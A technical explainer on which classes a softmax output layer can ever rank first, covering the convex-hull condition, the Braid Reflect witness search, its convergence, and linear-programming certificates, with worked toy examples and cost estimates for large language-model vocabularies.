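# Which classes can a large classifier output? Fast one-sided search backed by exact checks

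## Why can a classifier have classes it never outputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object, or a news story to one of a dozen subjects. A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and appending it to the text. When a neural network has many classes, there can be some that no input will make it choose. The cause is the geometry of the last step of the computation, so it can be studied without considering the training data or the earlier layers.

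### From features to a choice

Grivas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*, divides a network into two parts. The encoder, which is everything before the last layer, turns an input into a list of d numbers, the feature vector x. The output layer then computes one score for each of the n classes. For class i it holds a weight vector w_i, also d numbers long, and a single number b_i, the bias. The score, or logit, of class i is

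w_i·x + b_i

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The weight vectors together form a matrix W, which is why the literature writes the whole layer as Wx + b. Some models leave the bias out.

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Every class therefore gets a probability above zero, and classes with higher logits get higher probabilities. The argmax rule picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, so softmax doesn't change which class is picked.

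In language models, n is far larger than d. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has 262,144 tokens and 2,560 features, or about a hundred classes per feature, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). Its output layer holds 671 million weights. For DeepSeek V4, NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config* gives default values of 129,280 tokens and 4,096 features. Vocabulary size hardly changes as a family of models grows. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 152,000 tokens for every Qwen2.5 model from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and 201,088 for both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Feature counts stay in the thousands, from 3,072 to 5,120 in the eight open models in *From Associations to Activations* (2026). The design is close to universal, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) points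 out that architectures that differ in almost everything else share this single linear layer followed by softmax.

### Four classes and two features

A toy example with two features, no bias and four classes shows the problem. The table gives each class's weight vector and its logit for three feature vectors.

| Class | Weight vector | Logit at (1, 0) | Logit at (−1, 0) | Logit at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
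| A | (3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | (−2, 0.5) | −2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| T | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The classifier outputs A at (1, 0), B at (−1, 0) and T at (0, 1). It never outputs D. Without a bias, doubling x doubles every logit, so the output depends only on the direction of x. Of the 360 degrees of possible directions, A has the highest logit over about 159, B over about 165 and T over the remaining 36.

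When the four weight vectors are plotted as points in the plane, A, B and T are the corners of a triangle and D lies inside it. This triangle is the convex hull of the weight vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that if a word's weight vector lies in the interior of the hull, then for every feature vector some word on its boundary has a higher probability, so the classifier never outputs the interior word.

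With no bias, the logit w_i·x is how far the point w_i lies in the direction of x, multiplied by the length of x, so the top class is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction. A class whose point is inside the hull never comes top, because the hull extends beyond an interior point in every direction. The farthest points of the hull in any direction include a corner, and every corner is the weight vector of some class, so that class has a higher logit than the interior one. Each corner lies farther out than all other points in at least one direction, and a long enough feature vector in that direction brings the probability of its class close to 1.

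The remaining points lie on an edge of the hull, between two corners. They can tie for first place but never hold it alone, and Grivas counts them as unreachable. If ties counted, every class in every bias-free model would be reachable, because the feature vector (0, 0) gives every class a logit of zero. With ties excluded, a class in a model without biases is unreachable if and only if its weight vector lies in the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors. Two tokens with identical weight vectors therefore make each other unreachable.

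Having more classes than features makes unreachable classes possible but does not force them. Put the weight vectors on a circle and every one of them is a corner, however many there are. Godey and Artzi prove a result to the same effect, that two features are enough, at any vocabulary size, for some choice of weights to put the correct token first. What a shortage of features does force is a loss of rankings. There are 24 ways to rank four classes. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, show that with two features and no bias at most 12 of them can occur, and the weights determine which 12. D comes first in six of the 24, and the weights in the example happen to exclude all six. With thousands of features a clean sweep of that kind should be much rarer, and Grivas and colleagues found unreachable tokens in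 13 of the 150 models they tested. (Their word for such a class is "unargmaxable", and for a reachable one "argmaxable".)

### The condition with a bias

With biases in the layer, the test needs a more general form. Class t beats class i when its logit is the larger of the two, and t is reachable when a single feature vector makes it beat all the others at once. Moving everything to one side gives a system of inequalities:

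(w_i − w_t)·x + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every class i other than t

Class t is reachable if and only if the system has a solution. Each inequality cuts the space of feature vectors in two along a flat boundary and keeps one side, so the solutions, if there are any, fill the region that all these sides have in common. For T in the example, writing x as (x1, x2), the system is

- against A: 2·x1 − x2 < 0
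- against B: −3·x1 − 0.5·x2 < 0
- against D: −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 < 0

and the vector (0, 1) turns the left-hand sides into −1, −0.5 and −0.5. D's three inequalities contradict one another, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic to prove. For a single token of Gemma 4 E4B the system has 262,143 inequalities in 2,560 unknowns.

A class whose weight vector lies inside the hull of the others can still win if its bias is large enough. Suppose D has a bias of 0.1 and the other three classes have a bias of zero. At x = (0, 0), D has a logit of 0.1 and the others have logits of zero, so D wins even though its weight vector is still inside the triangle. Demeter and colleagues argued that a bias can only change the effect by a constant factor, and in one of their models the biases were small, averaging −0.13 for interior words and 0.02 for the rest. They are right about the probabilities, but a constant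 factor can be enough to change which class comes first. Since the hull of the weight vectors alone doesn't determine which classes can win when there are biases, Grivas and colleagues work with the inequalities instead.

With a bias, the size of the features also matters. D now wins only in a small triangle around the origin, and other classes may win only so far from it that no encoder would produce those values. The definition of a reachable class therefore refers to "allowed" feature vectors. Grivas and colleagues allow each feature to range from −100 to 100.

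The condition doesn't depend on the encoder, so if the system for some token has no solution, no encoder, however large or well trained, can make that token the top output. If the system does have a solution, a real input that produces the token may or may not exist. Changing the output side can help. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) add a second component that copies tokens from earlier in the text, and they mix its probabilities with those of the ordinary layer. In principle, the mixture could rank first a token that the ordinary layer never would, provided the token had already appeared in the text.

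### What the model loses in use

How much an unreachable token matters depends on how the model picks from its probabilities. Greedy decoding applies the argmax rule at every step, so the token never appears. Random sampling draws each token according to its softmax probability, which is never exactly zero, so an unreachable token can still appear. At x = (0, 1) in the example, the probabilities are about 39% for T, 23.5% each for B and D, and 14% for A, so a sampler would emit D almost one time in four. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and compares their overall probabilities. Grivas and colleagues left open what happens to unreachable tokens under beam search.

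Even with sampling, though, the token is at a disadvantage. D's probability peaks at barely more than 25%, at a point where B has 28%. It falls towards zero as the feature vector gets longer, and is already below 1% at (0, 10). When a model is confident, its logits are far apart, and an unreachable token has almost no probability even where it is the right answer. In an example from Demeter and colleagues, a model with an interior weight vector for "America" could not assign the word a high probability even after "the United States of".

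They also measured the effect in small language models. For each word, they took the highest probability it received anywhere in the training text, then averaged these values over the top 500 words in each group. In a model with 200 features, the average was 99.0% for words outside the interior group and 0.113% for words inside it. Interior words tend to be rare, which could lower their probabilities, but a simple model built from counts of three-word sequences averaged 12.5% on them, so at least some appeared in contexts that made them predictable. The sorting into groups was approximate, so these figures are good evidence that interior words are at a disadvantage but weaker evidence about any particular word.

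### One example against every possible case

A class is reachable if at least one feature vector gives it the largest logit. Such a vector is called a witness, and checking it means computing all the logits once and seeing which is largest. For Gemma 4 E4B, this takes about 671 million multiplications, the same work the model does for every token it generates.

A "no" covers every allowed feature vector, and there are infinitely many, so trial and error cannot establish it. T wins over a tenth of the circle, so random directions find a witness for it in about ten tries. A thousand random tries would almost certainly miss a class that won over only a millionth of the circle, and the results would look the same as they do for D.

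Computing the convex hull would show which classes a bias-free model can output, but it takes too much computation. Demeter and colleagues found that Quickhull, a standard algorithm for computing hulls, was intractably slow above ten dimensions. They instead used an approximate detector, which could be wrong in either direction. In a ten-dimensional test against the true hull, nearly every point it labelled interior was interior, but it found only 68% of the interior points.

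Other methods do give guarantees, either one-sided or exact. A one-sided procedure is always right when it gives one of the two answers, and otherwise returns "undecided". A search for witnesses is one-sided because a witness proves that a class is reachable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the class is unreachable. An exact check, which the literature also calls complete, can settle both cases given enough time and ideal arithmetic, because it either finds a solution to the inequalities or proves that there is none.

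Grivas and colleagues first run a quick search with a budget of a fixed number of steps per class, then run an exact check on the classes for which the search found no witness. These classes are the undecided remainder, which they call "potentially unargmaxable" tokens. The remainder includes every unreachable class, since those have no witness to find. It also includes any reachable class for which the search stopped too early. In the example, a search that stopped early could leave both T and D in the remainder, and its output would not distinguish them.

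## How does the cheap search prove a class reachable, and when does it fail?

Grivas and colleagues call their quick search Braid Reflect. For each class t, it moves a feature vector until t has the highest logit or 2,500 steps have passed. The name comes from the braid arrangement, the set of flat boundaries on which two classes have equal logits. The search for t uses only the n − 1 boundaries between t and the other classes.

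### The steps of the search

1. Start with x = w_t, the weight vector of the class itself.
2. Compute all the logits at x and find the class i with the highest.
3. If i is t, stop. The vector x is a witness.
4. Otherwise replace x by its mirror image in the boundary where i and t tie, and go back to step 2.

The search for class t starts at a point in the direction of w_t. Among vectors of a given length, the one pointing that way has the largest dot product with w_t, and so gives t its highest logit. If all weight vectors had the same length and there were no biases, every class with a unique weight vector would have the highest logit at its own starting point. In practice, another class with a longer weight vector can have a higher logit there, and then the search has to move.

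For the reflection, let g be the lead of class i over class t at x. The new point is

x + (2g / ‖w_t − w_i‖²) · (w_t − w_i)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The move runs at right angles to the boundary and ends as far beyond it as it began in front. It also reverses the lead exactly, so that t is now ahead of i by g. The formula takes no account of the other classes, and a third class may be on top at the new point, which is why the search repeats. Almost all the work of a step goes into computing the logits.

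In the running example, the search for T starts at (1, 1), where A has a logit of 3 and T has 2. The difference w_T − w_A is (−2, 1), whose squared length is 5, so the reflection adds two fifths of the difference to the starting point and arrives at (0.2, 1.4). There T has the highest logit, 1.6, compared with 0.8 for D, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, which proves T reachable after one reflection.

The search for D starts at (0.5, 0.5), where A wins. The first reflection moves x to about (−0.27, 0.65), where B wins, the second to (0.27, 0.65), where T wins, and the third to (−0.65, −0.27), where B wins again. Without biases, every boundary passes through the origin, so reflecting x in a boundary doesn't change its length. D's search therefore stays on a circle of radius 0.71 however long it runs, and a class other than D wins at every point it reaches.

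The search stops after 2,500 steps and leaves D undecided. In the published pseudocode, the outcome variable is named "unargmaxable" and starts as true, so a class that reaches the step limit is labeled unreachable. Grivas and colleagues interpret this label as "potentially unargmaxable", and anyone who reuses the loop without the exact check should do the same.

When the layer has biases, reflections can also move x outside the range from −100 to 100 that Grivas and colleagues allow for each feature. If the search finds t winning only outside this range, they still send t to the exact check, because t may also win at a point inside it.

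### Why it finds every reachable class in the end

Braid Reflect is a form of the relaxation method for linear inequalities, which dates from 1954. Shmuel Agmon published an analysis of the method, as did Motzkin and Schoenberg (1954) in *The Relaxation Method for Linear Inequalities*. The method starts from a point, picks an inequality that the point violates, and moves the point straight towards that inequality's boundary. The step length L sets how far the point moves, with L = 1 ending on the boundary and L = 2 giving a full reflection. De Loera, Haddock and Needell (2016) report in *A Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin Algorithm for Linear Feasibility* that machine-learning researchers don't know the method well and that some of its results have been rediscovered several times.

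The guarantee for full reflection rests on one inequality. Suppose that t is reachable. Its winning region is the set of points where t beats every other class outright. A small enough move from such a point changes no winner, so the region has room for a ball with some centre c and some radius r above zero. Now let x be a point where class i wins, at distance s from the boundary between i and t. The whole ball lies on the other side, so the distance h from c to the boundary is at least r. If u is the vector of length 1 that points straight across the boundary towards t's side, the reflected point is x + 2su, and

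‖x + 2su − c‖² = ‖x − c‖² + 4s u·(x − c) + 4s²

Since x lies s in front of the boundary and c lies h behind it, u·(x − c) equals −(s + h). The right-hand side then equals ‖x − c‖² − 4sh, so each reflection cuts the squared distance to c by at least 4sr.

For T's single reflection, let c = (0, 2). A circle of radius 0.33 around c fits in T's region, and the distance s is 0.447, so the inequality guarantees that the squared distance to c falls by at least 0.59. It actually falls by 1.6, from 2 to 0.4, because c is much farther than 0.33 from the boundary with A.

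The squared distance can't fall below zero, so the cuts can't add up to more than its starting value. Each reflection moves x by 2s, so the total path length is at most the starting squared distance divided by 2r, however many steps there are.

Ties aside, the search for a reachable class ends after finitely many steps. Suppose it ran forever. Its path has finite length, so x would converge to some point p. There are only n − 1 boundaries, so from some step onwards the search would use only boundaries that it returns to infinitely often. Each of these must pass through p, because x gets arbitrarily close to both p and the boundary. Reflecting x in a boundary through p doesn't change its distance to p, so x can converge to p only if it is already there. In that case x is on the boundary, where i and t tie.

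Motzkin and Schoenberg prove the same result for a slightly different procedure. Their procedure counts a tie as a success and always picks the boundary farthest from x, while Braid Reflect picks the rival with the largest lead. The distance to a boundary is the lead divided by ‖w_t − w_i‖, so the two rules can make different choices. Neither difference matters here because the argument above works for any violated inequality. Their theorem also requires the region of solutions to have full dimension, which the ball guarantees for every reachable class. When the region has lower dimension, they show that the search may circle it forever at a fixed distance. This can happen to a class that ties for first place but never wins alone.

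A tie can also stall the search for a reachable class. In a model without biases, the search for a class whose weight vector is all zeros starts at the origin, where every logit is zero. If the program breaks the tie in favour of another class, the lead g is zero, so the reflection doesn't move x and the search stays at the origin for all 2,500 steps. Yet the zero vector may well be a corner of the hull, which would make the class reachable. A small random change to the starting point would let the search move.

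The version of D with a bias of 0.1, which wins in a small triangle around the origin, is a harder test of the guarantee. The largest circle that fits in the triangle has a radius of about 0.05. From (0.5, 0.5) the search makes eight reflections and stops at about (−0.03, 0.17), where D has a logit of 0.174 against 0.148 for T and 0.140 for B. The path is 3.7 units long, just under the inequality's limit of 3.8.

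### Why this gives no useful step limit

The inequality limits the path's length but not its number of steps, since the steps can be very short. Even the limit on length depends on r, and nobody knows r before finding the region.

The search is slow when a class's winning region is thin. Take three classes without biases, with weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0.0001). These vectors form a very flat triangle, and (0, 1) is a witness for the third class, with a logit of 0.0001 against zero for the others. The third class's winning region is a wedge about 0.015 degrees wide, and the search starts almost 90 degrees away. Each reflection moves x to the other side of the wedge and only brings it closer by the wedge's width. The search therefore needs about 5,900 reflections, and a budget of 2,500 runs out before it is halfway. Trying random directions would take about 23,600 tries on average,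 only four times as many.

The usual way to prove that a method of this kind is fast fails at full reflection. For a general step length L, the calculation above gives a cut in the squared distance of

(2L − L²)s² + 2Lsh

Standard analyses measure the distance to the nearest point of the region, which may lie on the boundary, so that h is zero and only the first term is left. De Loera and colleagues state the resulting bound. After k steps, the squared distance to the region is at most

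(1 − (2L − L²)/H²)^k

times its starting value, where H is a constant that depends on the shape of the region. (The distance from any point to the region is at most H times the distance to the farthest violated boundary.) The quantity 2L − L² is largest at L = 1, where it equals 1. At L = 2 it is zero, the factor becomes 1, and the bound guarantees only that x gets no farther away.

De Loera and colleagues point to constructed systems on which the relaxation method takes exponentially many steps, so even a cleverer analysis would not produce a good limit for every case. Basu, De Loera and Junod (2018), in *On Chubanov's method for Linear Programming*, also report that the method converged poorly in early practice and that researchers preferred other techniques for years.

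If a class is unreachable, the search has no region to approach and never stops by itself. Its path may not show that the class is unreachable. Without biases, x stays at a fixed distance from the origin whether or not the class is reachable. With biases, x stays bounded in certain variants of the method even when the inequalities contradict one another. Amaldi and Hauser (2005) generalised the theorem that establishes this and worked out the size of the bound.

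In principle, a long enough run with L below 2 could distinguish the two cases. The weights in a computer are rational numbers, and De Loera and colleagues use the fact that if a system of rational inequalities has no solution, every point violates at least one inequality by at least 2 · 2^(−σ), where σ is roughly the number of bits needed to write the system down. For the 671 million weights of Gemma 4 E4B's output layer, σ is in the billions. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent a violation that small, so the bound gives no practical stopping rule.

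### Shorter steps, sampled rivals and the perceptron

Shorter steps can be much faster. On the flat triangle, L = 1.5 needs 22 steps where full reflection needs about 5,900, because each shorter step halves the sideways swing of x. But shorter steps lose the guarantee of getting inside the region. Motzkin and Schoenberg show that for L below 2 the points either enter the region or converge to a point on its edge, and that only L = 2 always gets inside a region of full dimension. In the search for T, a step with L = 1 goes from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.2), where A and T tie with a logit of 1.8. Without biases, shorter steps can also shrink x towards the origin, where every class ties. Full reflection avoids this by keeping the length of x constant.

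One remedy is to require t to win by a fixed margin, so that a point that comes close to meeting the stricter inequalities already meets the original ones. Basu and colleagues discuss this remedy and its drawback, which is that the stricter system may have no solution even when the original has one.

Textbook practice tends to mix projection and reflection. Censor and Zenios (1997), in *Parallel Optimization*, keep L strictly below 2 in their version of the method. They also relay a recommendation to start with L close to 1 and raise it towards 2 as the point nears the region. They describe a medical imaging algorithm that projects when far from its target and reflects when near it.

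De Loera and colleagues timed different step lengths on large random systems and found that L between 1.4 and 1.6 was fastest when the coefficients were independent, but L = 2 was fastest when the inequalities were highly correlated. The inequalities for one class of an output layer lie between these cases because they all contain the same vector w_t, which gives any two of them a cosine similarity of about one half when the weight vectors are random and of equal length. The best step length for a trained layer is therefore still unknown, but a trial on a few hundred classes would find it with little computation.

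The main contribution of De Loera and colleagues is to sample the inequalities. At each step, their method draws a random subset, finds the most violated inequality in it and moves towards that inequality's boundary. Smaller samples make each step faster but require more steps, and the fastest runs used intermediate sizes, such as about 5,000 of 50,000 inequalities in 100 unknowns. For Gemma 4 E4B, a sample of 5,000 rivals would cut the work per step about fiftyfold. The program must still compute all the logits before it accepts a witness, because a class that beats every rival in the sample may lose to one outside it. With L = 2, the sampled search keeps the guarantee of finishing (with probability 1), because the argument above allows any violated inequality and random samples eventually include one.

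Performance still varies widely from problem to problem. In one set of benchmarks, the sampled method took one-seventh as long as a standard interior-point solver on one problem and almost 200 times as long on another, although the two programs' tasks differed slightly. In *Sampling Kaczmarz Motzkin Method for Linear Feasibility Problems*, Morshed, Islam and Noor-E-Alam (2020) later sped up the sampled method on most of their test problems by also using earlier steps to compute each new one.

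The perceptron, a learning rule from 1958, belongs to the same family. When class i beats t at x, it adds the whole difference w_t − w_i to x, whatever the size of the lead. From (1, 1) it needs three updates to find a witness for T, at (0, 3.5), while Braid Reflect needs one. But its number of updates has a proven limit. To prove this for a model without biases, suppose some vector v of length 1 makes t beat every rival by at least m, and let R be the largest distance from w_t to another weight vector. Starting from x = 0, each update adds at least m to v·x, so after k updates x is at least km long. An update happens only when t is not ahead of i, so it adds at most R² to the squared length of x, which is therefore at most kR² after k updates. Hence (km)² ≤ kR², so k ≤ R²/m².

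Nobody can compute this limit beforehand, because m is unknown, but it still lets us conclude something from a failed run. If 2,500 updates produce no witness, then no feature vector of length 1 makes t win by more than R/50. We can draw no comparable conclusion from a full reflection search that fails after 2,500 steps.

### Why random weights are easy

Braid Reflect is slow in some cases, but it still works with thousands of features. Grivas and colleagues tested it on output layers with 10,000 classes, drawing the weights and biases at random between −1 and 1. Some classes were unreachable when there were very few features, but the researchers expect none beyond about 30 features. The search also became easier as the number of features grew, and in the largest layers it settled most classes in at most one step.

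A rough calculation explains this. At its own weight vector, a class has an average logit of d/3, the average squared length of such a vector. A rival's logit there is a sum of d products plus a bias. The products are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and the logit averages zero with a standard deviation of √(d/9 + 1/3), where the 1/3 comes from the bias. The highest of 10,000 such logits is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above zero.

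| Features | Class's own logit at its starting point | Best rival's logit there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 33 | 13 |
| 512 | 171 | 29 |

The first column of logits grows in proportion to d, and the second only in proportion to the square root of d. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so each class's direction overlaps little with any other's. The number of classes matters far less than d, and increasing it from 10,000 to 262,144 raises the 3.85 only to about 4.6. At 30 features, some classes with short weight vectors are still outscored at the start of the search, but they may still be reachable.

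Trained weights can be much harder to search than random ones. Grivas and colleagues found unreachable tokens in translation models with 512 features. The search averaged fewer than 1.2 steps per token in the language models they tested, but took thousands of steps in some translation models. The random-weight result therefore may not hold for a particular trained model.

### The earlier test for interior points

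The approximate test of Demeter and colleagues instead looks for weight vectors inside the hull, and it applies only to layers without biases. In their ten-dimensional check, it was nearly always right when it labelled a point interior, but it missed about a third of the interior points.

The "interior" label is thus good evidence, though not proof, that a class is unreachable. The "not interior" label becomes less reliable as the number of interior points grows. If 100 out of 10,000 classes are interior, the test misses 32 of them, and only about 0.3% of its "not interior" labels are wrong. If half the classes are interior, it misses 1,600, and 24% of those labels are wrong. It is hard to check whether the test does as well at 200 or 500 dimensions, because computing the true hull is too slow there.

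Braid Reflect is most reliable when it reports that a class is reachable, which is where this test is weakest. It supports that result with a witness, so the result doesn't depend on a measured accuracy rate, and it holds with or without biases and in any number of dimensions. If the search fails, the class may be unreachable, or its winning region may be thin, far from the starting point or outside the allowed range.

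## What settles the classes that the search leaves open?

For each class t that the search leaves undecided, Grivas and colleagues solve a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. These inequalities define t's winning region, so the solver determines whether the region is empty and therefore whether the classifier can output t.

### The largest ball in the winning region

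Any point in the region would do as a witness, but Grivas and colleagues look for the one deepest inside, the centre of the largest ball that fits. The unknowns are the centre x and the radius r. The programme is to maximise r subject to

- (w_i − w_t)·x + r‖w_i − w_t‖ ≤ b_t − b_i for every class i other than t
- −100 ≤ x_j ≤ 100 for every feature j
- r > 0

The distance from x to the boundary between classes t and i is t's lead over i divided by ‖w_i − w_t‖, so the inequality for class i keeps x at least r from that boundary and the ball on t's side. The inequality is linear in x and r because ‖w_i − w_t‖ is a fixed number. The condition r > 0 excludes points where t only ties with another class. Solvers satisfy inequalities only to within a small tolerance, so Grivas requires r to exceed 10^(−8) instead of zero.

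The limits on the features form a box, and without that box there may be no largest ball that fits inside T's region. In a model without biases, the region is a wedge that widens forever, so a ball can keep growing as it moves outwards. *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* (2026) warns that some solvers report unbounded problems like this as infeasible. A program that relied on that result would label a reachable class unreachable.

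The box also reflects the limited size of real features. Grivas ran 10 million sentence pairs through each of two translation models that have unreachable tokens. The features ranged from −57 to 59 in one model and from −95 to 94 in the other. The second range nearly fills the box, so other models may need a larger one.

The programme gives these results for three reachable classes from the earlier examples:

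| Class | Centre of the ball | Radius r |
|---|---|---|
| T | (15, 100) | 31 |
| D with a bias of 0.1 | (0.01, 0.12) | 0.05 |
| Third class of the flat triangle | (0.007, 100) | 0.013 |

The box limits only the centre of T's ball, so part of the ball lies outside the box. This doesn't affect the answer, because the centre is itself a witness.

At the centre, t stays the top class under any change to the features shorter than r. A large r therefore means that t can still win after a sizeable change. When r is small, the region is either tiny, like D's, or thin, like the wedge of the flat triangle, and an encoder would have to place the features precisely to land in it. Braid Reflect uses up its budget on that wedge, but the linear programme solves it easily because t has only two rival classes.

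The radius also depends on the box. Without biases, doubling the box's bounds doubles every r, so radii are comparable only when the box is the same. Grivas uses a box from −10,000 to 10,000 to test classifiers that assign several labels at once, whose regions are far more numerous and can be far smaller. This makes the balls large enough for the solver to detect.

The published programme has one gap, which occurs when classes i and t have identical weight vectors and biases. The inequality for i then becomes 0 ≤ 0 and holds for every x and r, so the solver can return a positive r even though t always ties with i. Computing the logits at the returned point reveals the tie, as does checking for duplicate rows before the first solve.

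### A certificate that a class can never win

If t is unreachable, there is a short proof of it, which anyone can check without the solver. It consists of a weight λ_i for each class i other than t, such that

- no λ_i is negative, and together they add up to 1
- the weighted average of the vectors w_i equals w_t
- the weighted average of the biases b_i is at least b_t

At any feature vector x, the same weighted average of the other classes' logits is then w_t·x plus the weighted average of their biases, and this sum is at least t's own logit. An average can't exceed all the numbers that go into it, so at least one other class has a logit as high as t's, and t's logit is never strictly the highest.

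For D in the running example, the weights are 0.3125 on A, 0.3125 on T and 0.375 on B. The averages of the two features are

- 0.3125 · 3 + 0.3125 · 1 + 0.375 · (−2) = 0.5
- 0.3125 · 0 + 0.3125 · 1 + 0.375 · 0.5 = 0.5

which is D's weight vector. All the biases are zero, so the third condition holds too, and D is unreachable. The certificate also shows how large a bias would rescue D. These are the only weights that average to (0.5, 0.5), so D becomes reachable as soon as its bias exceeds the weighted average of the others. Here that average is zero, and a bias of 0.1 is enough.

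Linear-programming duality guarantees that every unreachable class has a certificate when there is no box. Let m be t's smallest lead over any rival at x, which is negative if t is behind. For any non-negative weights that add up to 1, m is at most the weighted average of the leads, which is

(w_t − Σλ_i w_i)·x + (b_t − Σλ_i b_i)

If the weighted average of the vectors equals w_t, the part that depends on x vanishes, so m can't exceed b_t − Σλ_i b_i at any feature vector. Every such set of weights gives an upper limit on t's lead, and by the duality theorem the lowest of these limits equals the largest lead t can achieve. If t is unreachable, its largest lead is zero or less, so some set of weights gives a limit of zero or less and meets all the conditions for a certificate. If no weighted average of the vectors equals w_t, the lead can grow without limit and t is reachable whatever the biases.

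A solver produces these weights as a by-product. In the ball programme, each rival's inequality has a multiplier, and dividing the multipliers by their sum gives the λ_i. To get the weights this way for an unreachable class, one can drop the condition r > 0, so that the programme always has a solution. The class is reachable if the best r is positive and unreachable otherwise. For D, the best r is zero, at the origin, where all four classes tie.

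At most d + 1 of the weights need to be non-zero. For a token of Gemma 4 E4B, that is 2,561 classes out of 262,143. A certificate is hard to find, but checking the average then takes about 6.6 million multiplications, a hundredth of the work of checking a witness.

### What the box changes

When features can't exceed 100 in size, the average of the vectors no longer has to equal w_t. Suppose that it misses by some amount in each feature. The miss can add at most 100 times the sum of its absolute values to t's lead. The weights still prove that t can't win inside the box if

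Σλ_i b_i − b_t ≥ 100 · (sum of the absolute misses)

Suppose T has a bias of −70 and the other biases are zero. One fifth of A plus four fifths of D is (1, 0.4), which is 0.6 less than T's vector (1, 1) in the second feature. Inside the box, this difference raises T's logit by at most 60 over the same weighted average of A's and D's logits, which is too little to offset the bias of −70. T is therefore unreachable inside the box. Outside it, T wins at (40, 200), where its logit is 170 and A and D each have 120.

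A certificate that relies on the box therefore holds only if feature sizes are as assumed, while a certificate with no miss holds for all feature vectors. In a model without biases, this distinction disappears because any witness can be scaled down to fit in the box.

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Computing the Exact Convex Hull in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2025) also uses the sum of absolute misses, to test whether a point lies outside the convex hull of the others. It finds the weights on the other points that minimize this sum, and if the minimum is above zero, the point is outside. For T the minimum is 0.6, so without biases T's largest possible lead inside the box is 60, at (20, 100).

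### What one check costs

The programme for one class has n − 1 inequalities in d + 1 unknowns, plus the limits of the box. Nearly all the coefficients are non-zero, so a solver can't save work by skipping zeros, the way it can in many industrial problems. For Gemma 4 E4B, the coefficients alone take up 5.4 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

Interior-point solvers, a common choice for large problems, combine all the inequalities into a new square matrix at each step. For a dense problem, this takes about n · d² multiplications, d times as many as a step of Braid Reflect. The solver often needs only a few dozen steps, far fewer than a difficult search, but each step takes thousands of times more computation. In 2022, Grivas and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi and found the exact check slow for layers with more than about 1,000 classes.

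*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent timing for the output layer of Olmo 3 8B Instruct, an open language model with 100,352 tokens and 4,096 features. The commercial solver MOSEK took two to three minutes per problem, so checking every token one after another would take more than four months.

Their problems were slightly different. They asked whether the layer could put a given list of k tokens at the top in a given order, with all other tokens below. This also takes n − 1 inequalities, and when k = 1 it is the same as asking whether one token is reachable in a layer without biases. The problems are therefore the same size, but they may differ in difficulty. The timing comes from a single search for the shortest impossible list, which took about 30 minutes and ended at 2,481 tokens. Most of the lists tested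 were presumably long, and a long list imposes a strict order that a test of one token doesn't.

### Testing against fewer rivals

Finding the corners of a convex hull is a standard task in computational geometry, called redundancy removal. The classic method solves one linear programme per point, testing it against all the other points not yet eliminated. In 1994, Kenneth Clarkson published a method that tests each point only against the corners already found. Applied to an output layer, this method keeps a set E of classes known to be reachable and treats each remaining class t as follows.

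1. Solve the linear programme for t with only the classes in E as rivals.
2. If there is no solution, t is unreachable. The certificate puts weight only on classes in E, and it is valid for the full layer because the other classes can have weight zero.
3. If there is a solution x, compute all the logits at x. The class with the highest logit is reachable, with x as its witness, so add it to E.
4. If that class was t, move on to the next class. Otherwise go back to step 1.

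The class added in step 3 is always new, because t scores higher than every class in E at x. Each programme therefore either eliminates a class or adds one to E, so n programmes are enough for the whole layer. The argument also holds with biases and a box. Both answers are proofs, provided the solver's arithmetic is exact.

In *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, Avis and Jordan (2024) compared an existing program for Clarkson's method with their own program for the classic method. Both programs used exact arithmetic.

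| Points | Dimensions | Corners | Clarkson's method | Classic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,075 | 35 | 36 | 194 s | 9,518 s |
| 20,001 | 3 | 20,000 | 1,899 s | 4,833 s |
| 2,001 | 63 | 2,000 | 16,270 s | 27,042 s |
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 6,747 s | 15,067 s |

Clarkson's method was 49 times as fast when almost every point was redundant, but only about twice as fast when almost none were. Output layers resemble the second case, since nearly all their classes are reachable. After a successful search, E would contain almost the whole vocabulary, so the programmes would be almost as large as before. The classic method has the advantage that its tests can run in parallel. With 160 processor cores, Avis and Jordan cut the time for the 500 points from 15,067 seconds to 203.

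Clarkson's idea becomes more useful here if the set of rivals starts with any few classes that are likely to matter and grows only when step 3 finds a new winner. This works because step 2 doesn't require the rivals to be reachable. The rivals that won during the failed search are a natural choice. In D's search these were A, B and T, the same three classes that make up D's certificate.

The proof that Braid Reflect finds every reachable class uses only the rivals that the search meets. If t had a winning region against those rivals alone, the search would move past their boundaries after finitely many steps, ties aside. So if a search never ends, the rivals it meets are enough for a certificate. A search that stops after 2,500 steps may not have met them all, but the rest can be added to the set as the programmes find them.

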